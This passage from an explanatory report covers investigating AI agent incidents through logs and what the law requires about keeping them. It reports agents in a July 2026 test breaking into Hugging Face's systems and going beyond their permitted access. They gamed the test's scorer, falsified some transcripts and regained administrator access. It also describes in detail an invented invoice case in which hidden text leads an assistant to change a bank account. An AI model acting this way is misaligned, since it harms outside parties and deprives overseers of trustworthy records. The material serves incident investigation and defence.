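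The third part should state the limits of the search, because a search can only find what it covers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post about a case described below, points out that data may have left a system even if the reviewed logs show no bulk extraction. An auditor can check a claim such as "The finance log shows no other change between 31 August and 5 October", but not one as broad as "Nothing else changed".

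### From a phone call to a finding

In the invented accounts-payable case, the supplier phones on 5 October, three weeks after the run, to ask why nobody has paid invoice 5530. A clerk finds that the company paid it on 18 September, into account 00009036, which the supplier has never used.

The investigators preserve the records first, because later steps can destroy evidence. They copy the run's twelve log entries, the stored text of the invoice, the original email with its attachment, the description of configuration cfg-118, and the finance system's log. They record the hash of each copy and suspend any automatic deletion, though records that expired before the supplier phoned are already lost.

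Then they contain the agent and its credentials. The company holds all payments to the supplier, withdraws the assistant's permission to change bank accounts, and replaces the key to its service account. Nothing suggests that anyone stole the key, but they cannot tell from the finance log who used it, and replacing it is easy. If an agent is still sending out data, containment can come before preservation, because stopping the agent matters more than making a perfect copy.

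The timeline combines several systems' records:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | An administrator gives the assistant the tool for changing bank accounts | Description of cfg-118 |
| 14 September, 09:12:03 | clerk-04 asks for a check of invoice 5530 | Harness log, entry 1 |
| 09:12:06 | The invoice's text comes back from the tool, hidden paragraph included | Entry 4 and stored copy T-7719 |
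| 09:12:12 | The supplier's account changes from 00004471 to 00009036 | Entry 10, and change CH-40418 in the finance log |
| 09:12:15 | The assistant replies that the invoice is ready for approval | Entry 12 |
| 18 September | The company pays invoice 5530, $18,400 | Payment file |
| 25 September | The company pays a second invoice from the same supplier, $6,150 | Payment file |

The change number ties the harness's entry to the finance system's even if their clocks differ by a few seconds.

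To find the entry point, the investigators work backwards from the harmful action. The lineage records show that the new account number appears only in the invoice, which arrived with message 88213. They then replay the clerk's request 50 times with each of three versions of the invoice. The assistant changes the account in 43 runs with the original, in none without the hidden paragraph, and in one with a copy that gives the number but no command, so the command is the likely cause. The investigators cannot tell from the company's own records whether an attacker took over the supplier's mailbox or someone at the supplier added the text.

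Once investigators have explained a run, they have to find every other run in which the assistant read the same content, a step that is easy to forget. A search for the stored text's hash finds one on 16 September, when another clerk rechecked the invoice and the assistant changed nothing. A search for the account number finds an invoice from a different supplier, which has a different hash. The assistant read that invoice on 23 September and submitted a request to enter the same account number in that supplier's record. By then a new configuration held such changes for approval, and a clerk rejected the request. Nobody asked why the assistant had made it, though an inquiry that day would have prevented the second payment.

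To find out what was changed and what left the organization, the investigators compare the old and new values for every change the service account made in the period, and check where the payments went. They also read the assistant's replies in the affected runs for confidential details and outside web addresses, and find neither.

The last step is to repair the damage. A clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file and restores the old account, and the company asks its bank to recall the payments. The investigators remove both invoices from the mailbox the assistant reads and keep copies as evidence. If the assistant had a lasting memory, they would also have to delete every memory derived from the hostile text, including later copies.

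The finding might read:

> On 14 September 2026 the assistant, working for clerk-04, changed supplier V-2207's bank account to 00009036. Its permissions allowed the change, but the clerk had not asked for it. The likely cause was hidden text in the invoice attached to message 88213. The company then paid $24,550 into the account. A search of all runs from 31 August to 5 October found one other invoice with the same account number, and a clerk had rejected the resulting change. The replies in the affected runs showed no sign that data left the company. The investigators do not know who wrote the hidden text.

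Now suppose that entry 4 lacks the reference to the stored copy of the text. The investigators still know that the assistant opened the invoice, and the PDF is still in the mailbox. But the PDF looks ordinary on screen, and a fresh extraction may leave out the white text. If it does, the account number in the tool call has no known source. It could have come from a hidden instruction or a software fault, or the model could have made it up.

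Finding other affected runs is also harder. Investigators could search tool calls for the account number and would still find the rejected request. They would miss any invoice where the same paragraph gave a different account number, or where the model read the paragraph but did not act on it. To rule those out, they would have to inspect the invoices from every run under cfg-118, about 480 runs at 30 a day for 16 working days, using the same unreliable extraction.

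### Three kinds of cause

The invented incident had several causes, and Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for sorting them. The framework draws on aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes that can run from an organisation's habits to one person's mistake.

| Kind of factor | What it covers | In the invented run | Main evidence |
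|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, learning methods, system prompt and harness | The harness passed hidden text to the model without screening it | System prompt, logs of each harness component, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, and the information the agent meets | A hostile invoice, and a tool with far more access than a check requires | The user's request, outside content, tool versions, permissions and errors |
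| Cognitive error | A flaw in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model treated a stranger's text as an instruction | Reasoning text, replies and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws that an observer can see in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does. They accept that some causes fit two categories, and advise putting each of these in the category that best helps identify a fix.

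They separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask. The report should contain the exact version of the model and system, settings that are not sensitive, basic facts about the tools, and activity logs with private details removed. Behind it, the companies that develop and deploy agents should keep:

- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters and classifiers, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers for users and sessions
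- a log of changes to the model and the harness
- for each tool, the actions that the agent attempted, the information that came back, any errors, and how the agent gained access
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it

Logs often omit the state of the agent's environment. Ezell and colleagues give the contents of a shopping cart as an example. A browser agent might start with a cart that someone filled in an earlier session, and a log of the agent's own clicks would not show why it bought those goods.

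The evidence for cognitive errors is the weakest of the three, because it is mostly text the model generated. Ezell and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example. From public information, they can establish that a hostile email reached Copilot and that Microsoft's filters missed it. They cannot tell whether the model failed to recognise the commands as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. A company can usually begin repairs without knowing which, because better filters and narrower permissions help in either case.

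### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this while trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI had given them. It was not a prompt injection, because no outsider had planted instructions, although the agents did influence one another through messages they left in an internal store of software packages. The case is useful here because two companies had to work out what had happened from separate records.

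OpenAI, in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), describes a series of warnings before and after the break-in, which took place between 11 and 13 July:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | Agents went on using the store for messages in June |
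| 27 June | An alert about a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
| 5 July | An outage of the package store, then signs that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an intrusion, published the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
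| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | Staff began an investigation and soon stopped the running tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved outside OpenAI | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

The monitoring worked on 27 June, and responders connected the scan to the right test and knew that agents were using the store to exchange messages. They let the run continue, and a week later the leaders responsible for incident response still had not recognized the significance of the messages. More logging would not have helped if nobody acted on the existing logs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

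OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same login to the package store, which made reconstruction harder because an entry under that login did not show which agent had made it. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July.

An exact match between two companies' records finally revealed the connection. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found. OpenAI says it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. If either company had kept only a summary of events, they would have had no credentials or addresses to compare.

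Containment continued past the first day. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 19 July, agents running a different model had regained administrator access with key material left over from the earlier runs. Revoking known credentials is not enough if an agent has left copies of credentials, or the means to create new ones, where a later run can read them.

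Hugging Face meanwhile reconstructed the attack from its side, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its technical timeline at length. The company recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Many of the details came from the agents' logs, some of which Hugging Face retrieved from an outside server the agents had used as a base. It then matched those logs to its platform's records. Without the logs from that server, it would have seen only the part of the attack that touched its systems.

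Hugging Face described the extent of the intrusion more precisely as evidence came in. On 16 July, it knew of access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers. By 27 July, it had identified the customer content involved as five datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking tests. The only customer records the agents had read were operational data about searches. OpenAI's report in August added more details, including that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

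Investigators disagree about why the agents attacked, but the disagreement does not affect the timeline. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, sent staff to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning and over 70,000 messages and files from the message board, whereas Hugging Face inferred the purpose from recorded actions. Wijk and colleagues therefore had better evidence of the agents' purpose, although written reasoning has the limits already described.

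### Using a language model to read the log

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used agents based on language models to analyze 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days, but it does not report how often the agents made mistakes.

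The first models Hugging Face tried refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that security teams should not assume their investigation tools will work on real attack material. A company can test its chosen model beforehand by giving it an old incident log.

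Even when a model does not refuse to read a log, it can misread it. Wijk and colleagues had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". They spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI on the investigation. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Their program for sorting messages could not reliably separate attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they combined the two categories.

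In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had in places made the transcript show one command while a different one ran. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but an investigator cannot assume that a transcript matches the commands run on the machine without comparing them.

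Injected text in a log can also influence a model that reads the log. In the invented case, the stored invoice text includes an instruction for AI systems not to mention the change of bank details. A model that reads this text while summarising the run for investigators may leave out the change. Pasquini and colleagues' attacks worked by planting a false explanation in logs that a diagnostic agent read. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes printed misleading output aimed at the automated graders of their work, but found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

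A model that reads the logs is itself an agent with untrusted input, so it should have no tool that can change or send anything. Investigators can require it to cite a log entry number for every claim, so that a person can look up the entry. Citations don't reveal omissions, so ordinary code should first list every tool call that changed something, and a person can then check that the model's account covers each one.

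### Why a replay may not settle the matter

Replaying a run with the suspect text removed is the most direct test of cause, but several things can make the result unreliable.

A few uneventful replays are weak evidence that a document is harmless, because models usually choose each token partly at random, a process called *sampling*. An injection that works in 3% of runs has a 22% chance of failing in all of 50 replays, and that chance drops below 5% only at 99 replays. Using the original sampling settings and random seed can help, so Ezell and colleagues include both in the information an investigator needs.

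The original model may also be unavailable. According to Forlini, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and restricted researchers' access to it. This contains the model and preserves the evidence, but outsiders cannot replay any of the incident on that model unless OpenAI grants them access.

The agent's environment has also changed since the incident. A web page may have new text, a mailbox may hold more messages, and the supplier's record may already contain the fraudulent account number. Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to archived copies of tools' public documentation from the time of the incident. For everything else the agent read, the company can feed the stored tool results back to the model instead of calling the tools again. This works only until the model makes a call that it did not make the first time. The log has no result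 for that call, so the investigators have to invent one or use a live system that may have changed.

### Finding the step that went wrong

In a long run, the harmful action may follow from a mistake many steps earlier. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find such mistakes. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents that were trying to answer difficult questions. They call a step a *decisive error* if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step, the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the answer.

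Three experts needed 84 hours to label the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and were initially unsure of 15–30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues tested language models in three ways: giving them the whole log at once, giving them one step at a time, and having them repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the error. Even the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the faulty step in only 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains part of the gap. One agent may act many times in a run, so a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

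Later results are better, but still far from dependable. *DeFA* (2026) reran the step-by-step method on Who&When with three models. The method found the exact step in 22–27% of cases and came within three steps of it in 59–61%. The set-ups differ, so newer models may not account for the whole improvement. This accuracy is useful for showing a person where to start reading in a run of several hundred steps, but it is too low for the method's output to serve as the investigation's finding.

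Researchers have also changed how they test failure attribution. In Who&When, experts judged after the fact which error was decisive. *ReCast* (2026) describes a successor, Who&When Pro, built by inserting one controlled error into a successful run and keeping the case only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, although an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) grades a model's explanation of each faulty step and the action it proposes instead. This is closer to what an investigator needs, since a correct step number with a wrong reason leads to the wrong repair.

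The benchmarks behind these figures use failed tasks with no attacker, and the model has to search the whole run for an error. The figures therefore don't measure how often investigations of prompt injection succeed. In the invented case, the investigator already knows the harmful action and can trace its account number back to a source in one step. The benchmarks are a better guide to cases where nothing in the log stands out, such as a run that went wrong after a summary omitted a constraint.

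### The objection that logs come too late

A company could fairly question spending so much on records that explain a loss after it has happened. In EchoLeak, the data would have left as soon as the employee's screen displayed the answer, and no log could have recovered it. The invented company should choose a rule that a second person must approve each change of bank details over a perfect audit trail if it could have only one of them.

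After the first harm occurs, the company still has to determine the incident's *scope*. Without a record of what Copilot retrieved, a victim of EchoLeak would have to assume that the attacker got everything the employee could open. Scope also determines whom the company has to notify under the law or its contracts. Hugging Face promised on 16 July to contact any affected parties, and its reconstruction of the incident let it narrow the affected customer content to five datasets.

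Investigators can also use the record to stop the attack from happening again. Before anyone at the invented company knew of the fraud, its records already contained a second payment, made a week after the first, and another supplier's invoice with the same account number.

Finally, people or programs that read a log promptly can catch a problem before it does damage. In the invented example, the assistant changed the supplier's account number on a Monday and the money left on Friday. A program that flagged any new account number found only in an outside email would have given the company four days to phone the supplier. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate about an incident it had already studied closely, so it shows little about how the monitoring would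 handle a new one.

The alert of 27 June also shows that early detection does not guarantee a response. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Such a rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but that is reasonable when an agent can do damage in minutes.

### Cause and responsibility

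A technical investigation establishes how the harm happened. Deciding who is accountable for it is a separate task, and an agent's log contains only part of the information needed.

In his post on the Hugging Face attack, the security expert Bruce Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. One reader of Schneier on Security replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. Schneier and the reader disagree about what the people at OpenAI intended, what they should have foreseen and what the law requires, but not about what the agents did. The most relevant evidence would be records of human decisions, such as who advised on 27 June that the run could continue and what that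 person knew.

The same is true of the invented company. Its finding gives the hidden text as the likely cause, but several parties could bear some responsibility: whoever wrote the text, the finance lead who approved the bank-details tool, and perhaps the supplier, if poor security let an attacker use its mailbox. The configuration record shows that the finance lead approved the tool, but not whether anyone had warned of the risk. The contract with the supplier may determine who loses the $24,550, regardless of what the log contains. The log lists the clerk as the person the agent was acting for, but the clerk asked only for a check, which is a good reason not to treat the "acting for" field as proof of responsibility.

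Responsibility also affects who should investigate, since a company that may be at fault has an interest in the findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after the attack, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own work. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for their review, and their questions about missing data led the company to supply a fuller set of transcripts. But OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report, and its response to the warnings was outside their remit.

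## How much to keep, for how long, and what the law requires

An audit trail detailed enough to explain the invented fraud also contains a supplier's bank details, a clerk's questions and anything else in the prompts. The company has to decide how much of this text to keep, who may read it and when to delete it. The law leaves much of this open, so the decision depends mostly on what an investigation would need and what the stored text could expose.

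### Full text, metadata or a pointer

One reason to keep full prompts, inputs and outputs is that an injection is visible only in the text. Without the text, the log of the invented run would show only that the assistant opened an invoice, looked up a supplier and updated the supplier's bank account, as it would for a legitimate change of bank details. Nobody can predict which words an investigator will need to search for. A company that keeps the text can also check old invoices with newer injection detectors.

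A *metadata-only log* records that an interaction took place and what it touched, but not the text of prompts and answers. Leaving out the text avoids gathering in one place material that a company normally keeps under separate access rules, such as customers' personal data, passwords that a tool returned, and questions that staff would not want a colleague to read. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a guide from a maker of log-analysis software, gives two reasons for leaving conversations out of a general audit log: administrators could read them there, and an attacker who took over one administrator's account could harvest them. A full-text log also keeps copies of deleted material, so if an employee deletes a customer's email, its text survives in the log of every run that read it.

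The third option is a minimal audit record that holds identifiers, labels, decisions and hashes, and points to full text in a separate store that few people can open. Shah and Kathrotia design their records this way. A reviewer can then check permissions and approvals without reading anyone's correspondence, and the company can delete old text without breaking the hash chain. But the second store is as sensitive as a full log would be, and a pointer is useless once the text it points to is gone. The store also has to be compulsory, whereas Sharif makes it optional.

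For an agent that reads outsiders' text and can change records or see confidential data, the lean record with a compulsory text store is the best choice. The objections to full text are mainly about who can read it and for how long, and a company can limit both without discarding the evidence. Metadata is enough for the staff handbook agent. Its inputs are the handbook, whose old versions the company can keep anyway, and employees' questions about matters such as sick leave, which are private and would add little to an inquiry into injection.

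### Microsoft 365: where the text goes

Microsoft 365's unified audit log records only metadata. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft states that the log contains an identifier for the transcript but not the transcript. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, confirms that the log also omits the text of Microsoft 365 Copilot's prompts and responses.

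This appears to conflict with one page of guidance for Agent 365, a service for managing agents, where Microsoft writes that "prompts and responses are captured in the unified audit log". The next sentence lists what the events include, such as times, users and file references, but not the text of the prompts and responses. Most likely, this means the log captures the event and another tool displays the text. A company can check by looking up one test conversation in the log.

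According to Microsoft, the metadata in a Copilot record can list the files and emails that Copilot opened, the agent's version and the model's name. A yes-or-no field for each opened item shows whether Microsoft detected an injection, and a similar field for each prompt shows whether it looked like an attempt to bypass the model's safety rules. These flags are useful when the detector works, but Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email, so a flag based on it would have shown nothing wrong.

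The text still exists, in several places. Investigators can retrieve most of it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting evidence for legal cases.

| Text | Where Microsoft keeps it | How an investigator could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | A hidden folder in the user's mailbox | A keyword search returns only matching messages, unless the investigator also requests the conversation from 12 hours before to 12 hours after |
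| Copilot's saved memories about the user | A hidden folder among the mailbox's contacts | Legal holds do not preserve them |
| Copilot Pages, which are documents that Copilot drafts and the user edits | A SharePoint site | A search or hold that covers only the mailbox leaves them out |
| Files that a response refers to | SharePoint or OneDrive | The investigator has to select an extra option to collect them |

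Memories are the weakest point because hostile text can return through them. davidrobbins explains that deleting a conversation does not delete any memory derived from it, but a user can delete that memory even during a legal hold. In August 2026, Microsoft's product roadmap listed retention for Copilot memory as still in development (Microsoft, 2026).

Agent 365's audit log covers an agent's exchanges with people, tools and other agents, but eDiscovery covers only the exchanges with people. An investigator could therefore see that an agent had called a tool but find no stored copy of what the tool returned. Injected text usually arrives in a tool's reply, so the company would have to save those replies itself or recover the text from the original document.

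### Redaction and keyed hashes

A company can reduce what its text store exposes by removing or disguising sensitive values before saving them, but each method leaves the investigator with less information. The table shows what each method could do to the fraudulent account number in the invented run.

| Method | What the log shows | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 00009036 | Nothing |
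| Redaction with a general label | [BANK ACCOUNT] | The number, and any way to match the invoice to the tool call |
| Redaction with one label per value | [BANK ACCOUNT 17] | The number, unless someone kept the list of labels |
| Plain hash | e9c4... | The ability to read the number or search for part of it |
| Keyed hash | 71fa... | The same, and any use of the hash without the key |

*Redaction* replaces sensitive parts of a text with labels. A program chooses these parts, and in a fraud case they are often the evidence. If the invented company replaced every account number with the same label, the log would show that the assistant had changed one account to another, but nobody could trace the new number to the invoice. Giving each account number its own label preserves the match. Redacting only the sensitive values is also safer, because a program that removes whole passages might remove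 the hidden paragraph.

Plain hashes protect long, unpredictable text but not short values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so anyone who obtains the log can hash them all and look for a match, which takes an ordinary computer a few minutes at most. Names, dates of birth and staff numbers are open to the same attack. Sharif's claim that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original content is true of a whole email but not of these short values.

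A *keyed hash* (HMAC) mixes a secret key into the calculation, so someone who has the log but not the key cannot test guesses about the original value. Shah and Kathrotia recommend it for fixed identifiers in the audit record and keep the text needed for review in the restricted store. An investigator with the key can hash a suspect account number and find every run that contained it.

The search works only for exact values. "0000 9036" has a different hash from "00009036", so the harness has to put values into a standard form before hashing them. If the company changes the key every year, the same number has a new hash each year, and a search across two years needs both keys. If the company loses a key, it can no longer search the hashes made with it. Outside investigators also cannot compare the hashes with another company's, which would have hindered OpenAI and Hugging Face when they matched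 credentials.

Neither method works well for screenshots, because two pictures of the same page rarely have identical data. Shah and Kathrotia suggest blurring personal data before storage, or keeping only the relevant part of the screen. However, cropping may remove hostile text that was outside the part the agent clicked on.

People may also have a legal right to have their data deleted. Sharif's draft replaces a deleted entry with a *tombstone*, which keeps the entry's number, time and original hash and gives the reason for deletion. Software that checks the chain can then accept the gap. An attacker who could create tombstones could remove evidence and cite a privacy request, so each tombstone needs a named approver. With a lean record, the company can usually delete the text from the separate store and leave the chain unchanged.

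### A storage estimate

Cost is a weak reason to discard text, at least for a company of moderate size. Suppose a company's 20 agents each complete 500 runs a day, 250 working days a year. At 30 records per run, they produce 300,000 records a day. Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes per record. The other sizes in the table are assumptions.

| What the company keeps | Per day | Per year |
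|---|---|---|
| Lean records at 524 bytes each | 157 MB | 39 GB |
| New text, stored once, at 8 KB per record | 2.4 GB | 600 GB |
| The whole prompt, saved again at each of 10 model calls per run | 13.2 GB | 3.3 TB |
| Screenshots from one of the 20 agents, at 500 KB per record | 7.5 GB | 1.9 TB |

The average of 524 bytes gives equal weight to eight types of record, which range from 421 bytes for something the agent read to 711 for an action. A run that alternates between those two would average 566 bytes, which raises the estimate by only 8%.

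How the harness saves text makes a larger difference. Many agents, including Codex, resend their history with every model call. If each of *n* calls adds the same amount of new text, saving the whole prompt each time takes (*n* + 1)/2 times as much space as saving each piece once. That is 5.5 times for ten calls and about 50 times for a hundred. Recording only the new text at each call avoids this duplication.

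Screenshots take up the most space. In this estimate, screenshots from one agent that works through a screen take up three times as much space as the text from all 20 agents. Keeping a year of lean records, screenshots and text stored once would cost about $50 a month, assuming a price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Services that index logs for fast search can cost much more, so a company may choose to index only the lean records.

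### How long to keep it

A record has to last at least as long as the longest plausible delay before someone notices a problem, plus the time it takes to suspend deletion. If an agent keeps memory between runs, the period must also include the time between the run that read the hostile text and the run that acted on it.

In the invented case, the supplier phoned three weeks after the run because it was waiting for a payment. A supplier with less careful bookkeeping might not notice for months, and the fraud might then be found only in the annual audit. If the audit for a year ends the following April, a change made in January would go undiscovered for 15 months. The company might therefore keep its records for 18 months, which allows time to suspend deletion and a margin for a late audit. Sharif recommends at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others, and either period could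 be too short here.

Data leaks can take longer to discover than missing payments because no one is waiting for something to arrive. Customers often learn of a leak only when a researcher or vendor announces a flaw. A year passed between the first public mention of the gap in Copilot's audit log and Korman's account of August 2025. If a customer had kept logs for 180 days and then wanted to examine other activity from that year, they could have gone back only to February.

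The company doesn't have to keep everything for the same time:

| Records at the invented company | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lean records, authorization decisions and configuration history | 24 months | They expose little and help to explain any text that remains |
| Text from runs that changed something | 18 months | The annual audit may be the first check to find a fraud |
| Text from runs that only read and answered | 12 months | A vendor may disclose a flaw long after attackers could have used it |
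| Anything relevant to an open investigation | Until the case closes | Ordinary deletion would destroy evidence |

Default retention periods are seldom based on this reasoning. Microsoft keeps most audit records for 180 days. On its more expensive E5 licences, it keeps those from Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra for a year, and an add-on extends the limit to ten years. The period depends on the licence of the user whose action created the record, so some employees' records may have expired by the time of an investigation while others' are still available. A new retention policy applies only to records created after it.

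The text of Copilot conversations expires on a separate schedule from the audit records. The company sets how long to keep the text, and Microsoft periodically deletes expired messages, but a message with a one-day limit can remain searchable for 16 days. The company can also set the period for Copilot Studio conversations to zero. If the text expires first, the audit record contains identifiers for messages that no longer exist, and if the record expires first, the conversation remains without the list of files that Copilot opened.

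Before deciding how long to keep its logs, a company has to confirm that they exist. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* interviews Brandy Wityak, who handles complex incidents at the security company LevelBlue. She describes clients who took three days to report that they could not find the logs, or who found they had never stored them. The first records to disappear are usually the firewall records of connections to AI services, which are often the clearest evidence of what data left and when. Her cases involve *shadow AI*, meaning tools that staff use without approval, and she gives no figures. But approved agents depend on many of the same logs, which expire just as quickly.

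A company should not rely on the model's provider to supply text missing from its own records. The provider keeps data for its own purposes and under its own contract, and some customers choose a service that keeps nothing. Suppose the invented company's provider deletes requests after 30 days. It would still have had the 14 September request when the supplier phoned on 5 October, but would have deleted it nine days later. The provider's copy also cannot show whether the harness carried out a tool call or what the finance system did in response. The company should read the terms for the exact service it uses.

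### Which rules apply

Several laws and standards bear on these choices. Some are binding and others voluntary, and most were written for computer systems in general.

| Rule | Binding on | Specific to AI? | How long to keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Yes | At least six months for logs |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Organisations that handle personal data within its scope | No | No longer than the purpose requires |
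| HIPAA Security Rule | US healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors that handle electronic health data | No | Six years for required documentation |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | No | Three years for business communications, longer for some other records |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies; voluntary for most companies | No | The organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 24970, a standard in development | Nobody; voluntary | Yes | Other rules and the organisation's needs decide |

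### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as machinery, and AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services.

*Article 12*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes, and events that help monitor the system in use. The article sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification. That list includes the times of each use, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

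Article 19 requires a *provider*, who develops the system or has it developed, to keep the automatically generated logs that it controls. Article 26(6) places the same duty on a *deployer*, who uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Sharif's draft wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

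These duties apply to high-risk agents even if a company uses them only internally. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company that builds a high-risk agent for its own staff is both its provider and its deployer. If the company buys the agent instead, the vendor is normally the provider, and each must keep the logs it controls.

None of these duties applies yet to the uses in Annex III. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the regulation took effect on 27 July. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in its summary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS both give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

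Systems already in use by then may have a grace period under Article 111(2), which generally applies the duties to them only after a significant change in design. Relying on this is risky for an agent, because the company is likely to replace its model, add tools or widen its permissions, and any of these might count as such a change.

Two hypothetical agents illustrate the rules. The first reads job applications for a company's personnel department and ranks the candidates. It is high-risk even though only staff can start it, because Annex III includes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, such as putting interview dates into a calendar. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking candidates by their personal qualities usually counts as profiling.

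From December 2027, the company would therefore have to keep this agent's logs for at least six months. Article 12 does not explicitly require it to store the text of each CV. But a candidate could hide an instruction in their CV to rank it first, and a log of only names and rankings would not show it. A company would struggle to argue that such a log helps to identify risks. Six months may also be too short if a rejected candidate has longer to bring a discrimination claim.

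The second agent, the accounts-payable assistant, checks invoices and changes suppliers' records. Annex III includes neither task, so Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not apply to it. The assistant can cost the company thousands of dollars, but the Act's categories reflect risks to people's health, safety and rights, not the company's own exposure to fraud. If the company used another AI system to rate the clerks from the assistant's logs, that second system could be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

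### Personal data and employee monitoring

The GDPR applies to both the invoice assistant and the recruiting agent because their logs contain personal data. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires, but it doesn't set a fixed period. Keeping data because it might be useful one day is too vague a purpose, but a company that keeps invoice text for 18 months to investigate fraud found in the annual audit has a specific reason for that period.

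Keyed hashes and pseudonyms reduce the risk, but data protection law still applies to the log because the company can connect an entry to a person as long as it holds the key or the list of names.

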